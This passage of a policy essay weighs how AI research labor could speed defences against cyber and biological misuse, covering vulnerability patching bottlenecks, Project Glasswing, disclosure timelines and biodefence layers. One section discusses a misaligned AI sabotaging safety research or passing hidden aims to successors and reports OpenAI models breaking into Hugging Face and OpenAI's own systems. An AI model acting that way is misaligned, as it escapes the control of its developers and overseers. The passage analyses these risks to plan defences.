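Still, a planner with a one-year window needs restrictions to last only that long. If the dangerous capability will require a giant data center for the next two years, restricting access may protect the whole window. Toner objects to restrictions as a long-term answer but supports short delays.

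### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time that such delays provide the "adaptation buffer." It lasts from a capability's first appearance in the leading models until the capability is widely available, and during it people know what attackers will soon be able to do. A clear forecast can start the buffer before the capability exists.

For cyberattacks, the buffer now seems to be about half a year, judging by how far downloadable models trail closed ones. The developer's testing before release adds some time, but only for defenders with access to the model or the test results.

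People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by getting earlier warning of it. A six-month buffer is too short for the stockpile that took 8.4 months even with AI's help. If tests of unfinished models gave three months' extra warning, the stockpile would be ready with about two weeks to spare. Delaying the first release of a downloadable equivalent by three months would help just as much, and doing both could cover a slower project.

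Advance warning is useful only if someone acts on it. When OpenAI reported that its Deep Research tool was close to helping novices create known pathogens, Toner judged that the buffer for that capability had already begun. A planner who dates the buffer from the first attack would waste all of it. Fist and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how to respond to the evidence, so that early signs of a biological capability would start a build-up of protective equipment.

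The buffer can also end suddenly. Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Planners can't get those models back, so it is risky to rely on a defence that will be ready only on the last day of the expected buffer.

### Whether more labor helps the defender

Attackers gain labor from AI too. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws to study what happens when both sides invest more. In these models, growing investment favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

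A toy version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number

100 × p × (1 − p)

If the defender finds flaws but gets only half of the fixes installed in time, the average is 100 × p × (1 − p/2) instead.

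| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every fix is installed | Usable flaws if half are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If every fix is installed instantly, better tools on both sides leave the defender worse off until each side finds half of the flaws, and then much better off. If half of the fixes are never installed, better tools never weaken the attacker's position. Extra labor for finding flaws is therefore far less useful if nobody works on getting the fixes installed.

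Who gets the labor first also matters. If the defender finds 90% of 100 flaws, the attacker finds 50%, and every fix is installed, five usable flaws remain, compared with 25 when both find 50%. A planner can use the adaptation buffer to give defenders this kind of lead. The toy model understates the risk to defenders in one way, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Even if both sides find 99% of the flaws and every fix is installed, the attacker has a 63% chance of having at least one usable flaw.

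Fist and colleagues think that speeding up defences may be enough in cybersecurity, but that attackers have the advantage in parts of biology, where a pandemic can spread faster than people can install protection. In those areas, they would also restrict access to some capabilities.

### Defensive research that helps attackers

A planner can also be wrong about which side a technology helps. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers used it to build stealth aircraft.

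Much defensive work is obviously useful for attack too. For example, a program that helps a hospital find security flaws could also help a thief. Tools for cooperation can be misused as well. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that some of them could help a small group hold on to power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make extortion easier.

Buterin replies that borderline cases don't make the distinction useless. That is fair, but Sandberg gives more practical guidance. A technological fix is most likely to work if it acts directly on the problem, if people can agree on how to measure its success, and if researchers can improve a technique that already exists. Masks meet all three conditions. A tool meant to improve public debate probably fails the second, because people disagree about what better debate would look like.

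A planner can also choose a form of output that is harder to misuse. For example, an AI agent can send a tested patch to a program's maintainers without publishing instructions for exploiting the flaw it fixes. Attackers can still study the patch to find the flaw, but the defender gets a head start.

These judgements matter more because a group can act alone. Forethought sees this as an advantage, since one group can speed up a helpful tool by itself, while delaying a harmful one usually requires many groups to agree. Sandberg makes the same point about funding. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of recognising a good project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pay for it. But if each has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is also an 89% chance that at least one will pay for that. Funders should therefore consult each other before backing anything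 that could plausibly be used in an attack, but they need much less caution when funding air filters.

### What a small speedup is worth

According to Forethought, even a change of a few months could matter a great deal, because it might reverse the order in which a dangerous capability and its remedy arrive. Suppose attackers will get a new capability in month 10 and the remedy will be in use in month 12. Speeding up the remedy by three months would put it in use in month 9, a month before attackers get the capability.

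The value of a speedup depends on how soon an attack would follow. If an attack has the same chance h of succeeding in each month without the remedy, the chance of at least one success over m months is 1 − (1 − h)^m. The table compares the effect of a three-month speedup on a remedy that would otherwise be slightly late and on one that would otherwise be very late.

| Monthly chance of a successful attack | Remedy 2 months late | Remedy 14 months late |
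|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% falls to 0% | 51.2% falls to 43.1% |
| 50% | 75.0% falls to 0% | Stays above 99.9% |

If attacks are rare, each month without protection adds about the same risk, so reversing the order isn't especially important and a late remedy is still well worth speeding up. If attackers would strike almost at once, speeding up a remedy by three months may help only if it then arrives before the attack. The planner should then choose remedies that can arrive in time and drop the rest, unless a second attack is likely.

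Forethought proposes four ways to bring useful AI tools into use sooner, the last of which is to shorten the delay between finishing a tool and deploying it. The table applies all four to an imagined tool that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

| Lever | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect good examples and build tests that score the tool | Have experts label dangerous and harmless orders |
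| Scaffolding | Add software and extra training that help an existing model do the task | Connect the model to databases of known pathogens |
| Computing power | Persuade companies or governments to reserve it for the task | Reserve chips to try out thousands of disguised orders |
| Adoption | Remove whatever stops people from using the tool | Make it cheap and simple enough for small DNA suppliers |

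Scaffolding can be worth building even if the next model makes it obsolete, as long as it helps during a few critical months. Computing power matters more as AI does more of the research, because moving chips between projects then moves most of the labor too. Safety work gets only a small share of Anthropic's automated research, so the company could double that share with one decision.

Past projects suggest that large speedups are possible but usually expensive. Fist and colleagues point to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings also came at least a decade early, but regards them as poor guides because each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more ordinary success. The price of a solar module falls by about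 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so three doublings roughly halve it. Buying a defence early can therefore make it cheaper for everyone later, at least if it is mass-produced.

Starting too early can waste labor. When Fist and colleagues wrote, it would have been extremely expensive to prove mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure, but they expected that better AI might suddenly make it affordable. In such cases, they advise leaving the main job for later and preparing for it now, for instance by fixing the slow procurement rules that would stop governments from buying the new software. In the two-risk model, this means using early labor to shorten the delivery time and later, more plentiful labor to do the technical work.

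### Tools that companies would build anyway

Companies have many reasons to build defences. A bank that loses money to hackers will pay for better security, so a foundation that builds the same product may achieve little. Forethought accepts much of this objection. It thinks outsiders might bring the most profitable or fashionable tools forward by only a few weeks or months, but could bring others forward by many months or even years.

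A planner should count only the time a project gains over what would have happened without it. Suppose a company will release a security tool in month 8, and a foundation could have it ready in month 7. Another tool has no obvious buyer and would arrive in month 30, but the same labor could deliver it in month 12. The first project gains one month and the second gains 18. If the danger comes in month 9, though, neither project changes whether people have protection by then, and the labor should go elsewhere.

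Gaps are most likely where whoever pays gets only a small part of the benefit. A bank will protect its own accounts, but it has less reason to pay for securing free software that thousands of other companies also use. Buterin observes that even the schemes he helped develop to fund such shared goods tend to reward visible projects, while background software gets little or nothing.

Better incentives might fill some gaps without using research labor. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners a reason to pay for security in advance. Liability would probably work best on large companies, since a small clinic might be unable to pay for good security or for the damage.

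### A misaligned system inside a developer

Defences in the outside world may do nothing against a misaligned AI that hasn't left its developer's systems. It could sabotage safety research, or give its successors the same hidden aims, without hacking a hospital or releasing a virus.

Buterin replies by asking how an AI would take over the world. It might hack computers, create a plague or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another, and there are defences against each of these. That is a good reason to count some protection against misuse as protection against misalignment too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them there. But the models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, where outside defences would not have helped.

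The adaptation buffer doesn't help much against misalignment either. A developer usually has a capability for some months before most attackers can misuse it, but a misaligned system may be dangerous as soon as the developer has it, so the buffer can be zero. Toner says that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to it.

Forethought avoids the problem by defining helpful tools broadly enough to include automated alignment research, which could keep safety methods from falling behind if it arrives early enough relative to automated capabilities research. This reply is sound, but under the broader definition a planner can't tell from "speed up defence" how to divide labor between protecting the world and protecting people from the developer's own models. Outside defences deserve less of the labor if a misaligned system could do its worst damage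 without leaving the company.

### If AI advances too fast for defence

Buterin writes that the best objection to his first essay came from people in AI safety. They said defences would be a fine plan if powerful AI were 50 years away, but with only a few years left, people also have to slow down the dangerous work. Toner similarly concedes that she doesn't like humanity's chances, even with good use of the buffers, if several new threats arrive within a few years along with economic and political turmoil.

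If liability rules aren't enough, Buterin's main proposal is a way to pause industrial-scale computing. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. Withholding the permit could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two while leaving consumer devices running. He thinks a year of wartime effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He calls the pause a stopgap, because a laptop in about five years will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

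This kind of pause has a serious drawback for a planner who relies on AI research labor. Buterin wants the permit to cover every industrial chip or none, so that armies can't get exemptions, but this means biodefence researchers couldn't get them either and would lose nearly all their AI labor. Such a pause would suit projects that have finished their research and are waiting for factories, builders or legislatures. A planner who expects a pause should have AI agents complete the designs and analysis first.

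## If misuse binds first: finding and fixing software flaws

If cyberattacks seem likely to close the window first, the obvious job for AI research labor is to find and fix flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power companies run. AI is already very good at parts of this. But a flaw stays dangerous until whoever runs the software installs a fix, and AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them.

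### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Finding flaws is no longer the slow part. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in the academic test CyberGym at the start of 2025, and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older model.

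Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real and judge how serious it is. AI can reproduce many flaws by itself, but its severity ratings are only roughly right. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. This step is limited by how much time skilled reviewers have.

AI can also write patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The agency planted flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix the flaws without human help. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have improved a great deal since then.

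The main limit on patching is now the maintainers, the people who look after a program and decide what goes into it. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. A patch can pass every test and still break something users depend on, so a careful maintainer wants to understand it before accepting it. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies can move faster with their own code. Customers of an Anthropic product for scanning and repairing code patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks.

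Installing the patch is up to whoever runs the software. A phone can update itself overnight, but a power company may have to test an update on old equipment and wait weeks for a safe time to switch a system off. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. AI agents can list the machines that need an update and test it on a copy of the network, but they can't make the company accept an interruption to its service.

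### Replacing weak code

Developers can also remove many flaws at once by rewriting old code in a safer language. In older languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes automatically. About two thirds of the 95 public vulnerability records that Anthropic lists from its scans of open-source software are memory errors, so the benefit could be large. (The sample includes a lot of old C code, so the share is probably lower for software in general.)

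AI can do much of the rewriting, but developers still have to show that the new program does everything the old one did, including odd behaviour that other software relies on. Users also have to switch to it, so testing and adoption are likely to take longer than writing the code.

Removing or switching off code that few people need often takes less work than finding and fixing its flaws, and it leaves attackers fewer places to look. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to do this on 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called the approach "the one thing that reliably works".

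A machine-checked proof gives the strongest assurance. Someone writes down exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof that the code does it. AI has become good at writing such proofs, and people don't have to trust the AI because the computer does the checking. People must still get the description right, since a proof that a program meets the wrong description doesn't make it secure. The work is therefore limited by the time of people who know what the software should do. With only a year available, proofs and rewrites make most sense for small, heavily used components, such as the code that handles encrypted connections.

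### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a capable model before attackers have one like it. It began on April 7, 2026, with Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without good safeguards.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promises up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to the programme's home page, *Project Glasswing*. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security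 requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second access programme and created three tiers, as Drew Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The broadest tier is for defensive work, and small hospitals, town utilities and individual maintainers can apply. The second is for organisations that test security by simulating attacks with the owner's permission. The third covers systems such as power grids and payments between banks, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government. Organisations in every tier must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse, though it plans to offer an alternative.

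Wider access makes the vetting more important. In a test of multi-stage attacks, the publicly available model always refused at the first prompt. Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts in the defensive tier and none in the second tier, where the model completed 34 of 50. If a criminal group got into the second tier, Anthropic would have to rely on monitoring to catch it.

In a survey, some of the Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. Fewer than half of these partners said how many flaws they had patched. The figures show that the model finds flaws, but they don't measure how much safer anyone became.

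Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes these counts on a public dashboard, here as of November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. The two big drops are still clear at review, where only 17% of the suspected flaws had been looked at, and at patching, where maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. The share patched has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch has roughly tripled.

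### VulnCheck's count

The security company VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result a "staggering failure" and notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2.

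Some of this criticism goes too far. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The ledger also seems to lag behind the dashboard. In September, the ledger showed 202 fixes, while VulnCheck noted that Anthropic was claiming 421. By November, maintainers had patched 208 more flaws by that broader count, compared with 15 more in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

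However, the main criticism, that few flaws are being patched, holds up. Even by Anthropic's own count, the number of suspected flaws grew by 11,813 over roughly the same two months, or about 57 for every new patch. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

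Anthropic's attempt to get around the shortage of reviewers has moved some of the work to maintainers. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen weren't security flaws, six were minor, and nine still needed an assessment. Developers have been checking curl for decades, so other programs may well yield better reports. But volunteers have less time for real flaws when they spend it rejecting false alarms.

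### More flaws, but few attacks on them

The surge in discovered flaws extends well beyond Glasswing. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft can fix so many because it controls its own code, employs people to repair it and can send updates to most customers automatically.

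Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that over 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The share is similar so far for flaws found by AI, at 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) in VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year.

Attackers exploit only a small share of software flaws. Defenders can't know in advance which ones, but they can make reasonable guesses. A flaw in a program that anyone on the internet can reach is usually more urgent than one on an isolated machine. AI labor that helps a hospital sort its 500 known flaws by exposure may therefore protect it better than labor that finds another 500. Serious flaws are still worth fixing even when attackers seem unlikely to use them, since one attack on a critical system could do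 enormous damage.

### The PHP emergency

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

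By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. Defenders seem to have kept ahead of attackers for the first five days, though that is weak evidence about sites that stayed unpatched for months.

Once the fixes were out, more AI labor for finding flaws would have made no difference. The outcome then depended on how fast millions of site owners could install the update, and whether they could protect their sites in the meantime. The BBC could restrict access because it had staff who knew how, but a small charity whose website a volunteer built years ago may not know that it uses PHP. A planner could prepare for the next emergency by having agents build tools that find the owners of such sites, test their updates and restore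 the old version if something breaks.

### Where the next unit of labor should go

The slowest step determines how much protection the process delivers. Suppose agents find 1,000 flaws a month, reviewers can confirm 300, maintainers can patch 100, and operators can install 60 of those patches in time. Doubling the number of flaws found or patches written still leaves 60 installed patches unless operators can install more. In the two-risk model, k would be close to zero for finding more flaws and much higher for helping operators install patches.

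For open-source software, additional labor should go to fixing flaws and deploying the fixes. Agents can remove duplicate reports, write patches with tests, adapt the patches to older versions still in use, and check whether an update will break other programs. Anthropic already attaches a candidate patch to its reports where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports.

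Funding people may do more good than funding more agents. Glasswing's original pledge offered up to 25 times as much in model credits as in donations. Partners can use the credits to write patches too, but a funder who wants more patches accepted should probably spend a much larger share on paying maintainers and reviewers. Anthropic has moved somewhat in this direction with a programme that sends engineers to work on site with critical infrastructure operators.

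Looking for more flaws still makes sense in some places. Perhaps nobody has scanned the software in an old water plant, and a company with idle repair staff can use a longer list of flaws to fix. More searching could also turn up a few flaws that are worse than any already waiting for a patch. But by May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported, so those maintainers already had plenty to fix.

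### Whether reporting flaws helps attackers

The best argument against large-scale flaw hunting is that it may help attackers. A report can leak, as happened with PHP, and attackers can study a patch before most users have installed it. Under the usual rules, the finder also publishes the flaw after a deadline, whether or not a fix exists. If nobody else would have found the flaw, it might have been safer to leave it alone.

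The strength of this argument depends on how soon an attacker would find the flaw anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of finding it each month, or about 6% over a three-month deadline. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to 49%, and keeping quiet offers much less protection.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different finders now discover the same flaw more often, though it gives no figures. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix newly reported flaws of high or critical severity before it publishes them, and 45 days for other flaws. It will still agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details.

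There is some independent evidence of rediscovery. VulnCheck found flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them, including one in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had already found and helped fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck is probably wrong to treat them as a sign that others are finding the same flaws.

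So far, few attackers seem to have benefited. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, and Anthropic has kept the details of most reported flaws secret, so this is weak evidence about what will happen when it publishes them. A better test will come in January, when Anthropic plans to start publishing serious flaws that maintainers have left unfixed well past the old deadline.

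A shorter disclosure deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. If a maintainer needs 60 days, publishing on day 30 gives attackers a month with a known flaw and no fix. Finders can reduce this danger by reporting the worst flaws first, attaching a tested patch to each, and holding back minor ones until the maintainer has caught up.

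## If misuse binds first: biodefence

Nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus overnight, the way a software company can patch millions of computers. Someone who wants to start a pandemic mostly lacks knowledge and practical skill, and AI can supply at least some of both. Defenders mostly lack physical things, such as factories, stockpiled masks and clean air in buildings. IFP therefore expects AI to speed up attackers more than defenders in biology, and Scharfman and Strahle (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Biosecurity Strategy*.

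It is less clear how much AI already helps a beginner. According to IFP, the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, but models have kept improving since, including on laboratory troubleshooting tests. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) points out that an attacker will still need to do physical laboratory work for the foreseeable future. Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) calls for several layers of defence to be in place before anyone shows that an AI-enabled weapon works. That seems right, because most layers take more than a year to build from nothing.

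Biodefence has five main layers. Companies that make DNA can refuse dangerous orders, and sequencing can reveal an outbreak that has already begun. Masks and clean air slow the spread, which gives scientists time to produce vaccines and treatments.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. Voluntary US guidance from 2010 asks these companies to check both the sequence and the customer. Edward You, who worked on the guidance for the FBI, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group working on it knew much more about recognising dangerous sequences than about judging customers' intentions.

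AI labor is well suited to improving the sequence check, because developers can quickly test screening software on orders they already know to be dangerous or harmless. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four recently patched programs on fragments of harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Two programs detected the fragments reliably, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for new methods because AI design tools keep improving.

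Better software protects people only if companies use it. The latest US policy covers federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to pass existing draft legislation that would cover all other buyers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling in the US.

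The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, as described in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless could still go to one of them, so the funder also wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers are careless.

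### Detecting an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients arrive with unexplained symptoms. That may be far too late if the symptoms look like flu or take years to appear. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can pick up a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie discussed this method with 80,000 Hours while he led the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra worked. One of the programme's grantees, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, was analysing sewage from more than 20 places in the US. He expected that by the end of that year it could detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it, which he considered quite late. His plan for biodefence, *The four pillars* (2025), aims for detection at about 0.1%, at a cost of less than $100 million a year.

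The value of that improvement depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every three days, a warning when 1% of the population has caught the disease comes about 17 days before half has, and a warning at 0.1% comes about 27 days before. The earlier warning requires roughly ten times as much sampling and gains 10 days. If infections double once a month, the earlier warning gains more than three months. Sequencing is therefore most useful against a disease that spreads slowly without obvious symptoms, which is the kind hospitals are most likely to miss.

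Sewage contains enormous amounts of harmless DNA. AI agents can write software to filter it out, learn what is normal for each city and flag unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. But people still have to collect the samples, run the sequencing machines and get permission from each city. IFP recommends that the US spend $80 million a year on adding this kind of sequencing to its existing monitoring of travellers, sewage and patients.

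### Respirators for essential workers

Snyder-Beattie's favourite equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters. A typical one lets through about 1% of the particles in the air. If a sick person and a healthy person both wear one that also filters exhaled breath, only about one particle in 10,000 (1% of 1%) gets from one to the other. He thinks that might be enough to stop any airborne disease from spreading between people.

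Essential workers, who run things like power plants, water systems and hospitals, need the masks most. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts their number at about 50 million in the United States. In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks, enough to give each worker a new one daily for only about 10 days.

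Reusable masks cost about as much as disposable ones and would last much longer. By Snyder-Beattie's figures, six months of disposable N95s cost roughly $45 to $90 per person. An elastomeric respirator costs $20 to $80, works for six months without new filters and keeps for over ten years in storage. He estimates that the US could stockpile 30 million of these respirators for less than $500 million, and he is fairly confident that a simpler design could cut the price to $10 each, or $300 million in total.

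AI labor can help design the new mask and work out who needs one and how to deliver it within a day. Factories then have to make the masks, and people have to test them on real faces, where beards break the seal. Snyder-Beattie admitted he had never worn such a mask for a full working week.

Persuading a government to stockpile respirators may take longer than making them. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* describes a two-to-three-year campaign to get one country to commit. A group of philanthropists could skip the campaign and buy the respirators themselves.

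### Cleaner indoor air

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. If a disease spreads only from person to person, they can do that safely by staying apart. But a pathogen that survives in soil and dust, as mirror life might, could get into their homes.

Far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air, are a promising long-term answer, but Snyder-Beattie doesn't think anyone could install them everywhere within two years. Glycol vapour, which is used in theatrical fog machines, may be quicker to deploy. The US already produces enough of one type of glycol to treat all its industrial floor space continuously. In tests from the 1940s, the vapour cut airborne germs by a factor of about 10,000, though Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of about 30 in an ordinary building, because fresh air carries the vapour away.

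Households could also improvise filters. About 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, the type hospitals use, and home insulation might work as the filter material. Snyder-Beattie wants a team to test such methods and write a guide, or train an AI assistant, that would let randomly chosen people protect a building within two weeks. He thinks the team could finish by the end of 2027 on $5 million to $10 million a year.

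This is a very good use of AI labor because agents can model the airflow in thousands of building layouts and adapt the instructions to materials that people in different countries have at home. Someone still has to build the filters and measure the air, and more computing can't establish within a month whether breathing glycol vapour for a year is harmless. IFP recommends that the US government fund large trials of both the vapours and the lamps.

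### Vaccines and treatments

The other layers allow time to get a vaccine or treatment ready. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to be able to develop a new vaccine in 100 days. But Snyder-Beattie points out that the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks, so a vaccine on day 100 would have come about two months after most people were infected.

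Scientists can't make every vaccine in advance either, because an attacker could choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover. Snyder-Beattie hopes AI will one day design a set of effective drugs as soon as scientists sequence a new pathogen, but he doesn't think that could happen within two and a half years.

AI can already help researchers choose candidates and plan trials. After that, progress depends on laboratories, volunteers, regulators and factories. IFP therefore proposes paying to keep factories on standby and promising in advance to buy antivirals that work against many viruses.

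### The case for simple physical measures

An attacker could choose from too many pathogens for defenders to prepare a specific response to each. Snyder-Beattie argues that every pathogen still has to enter the body, usually through the lungs, and that a good filter stops particles whatever they carry. Masks, protected buildings and early detection could therefore keep power and water running while scientists look for a cure. He estimates that these three measures could be widely available by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, his team thinks the whole plan would cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

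The physical reasoning is convincing, but the estimate comes from the people promoting the plan, and they have tested few of its parts in realistic conditions. Snyder-Beattie blames shortages and weak motivation for masks' failure to stop COVID, and expects people to be far more careful with a disease that kills nearly everyone who catches it. If so, the plan would work least well against a pandemic of moderate severity, which is also less likely to close the window.

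The plan also works less well when several disasters happen at once. Masks in a warehouse don't help much if a cyberattack has stopped deliveries, and Snyder-Beattie concedes that the plan isn't robust to a biological attack that follows a nuclear war. Masks also protect less against germs in the environment. There is no infected person to wear a second mask, so the wearer gets only the hundredfold protection of a single filter.

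Snyder-Beattie published the plan in October 2025, so anyone starting from scratch in December 2026 has only about half as long to meet the same deadline.

### Rosalind Biodefense and IFP's recommendations

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. A month later it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers free use of the model for defensive projects. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the first partners. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does, so it could recognise new dangerous designs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using AI to help design and test medical countermeasures. OpenAI is also giving access to CEPI and to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments.

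OpenAI's action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) covers masks and clean air as well as medicine. It acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. The plan sets no deadlines and commits no specific amount of computing power, so a planner can't tell how much labor OpenAI will supply or what still needs funding.

IFP's recommendations from August mostly require money and legislation. Congress would have to pass the screening law and fund the national stockpile and the standby factories. AI has a direct role in only a few of the recommendations, such as searching the sequencing data for new threats.

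### Cotra's comparison with AI risk

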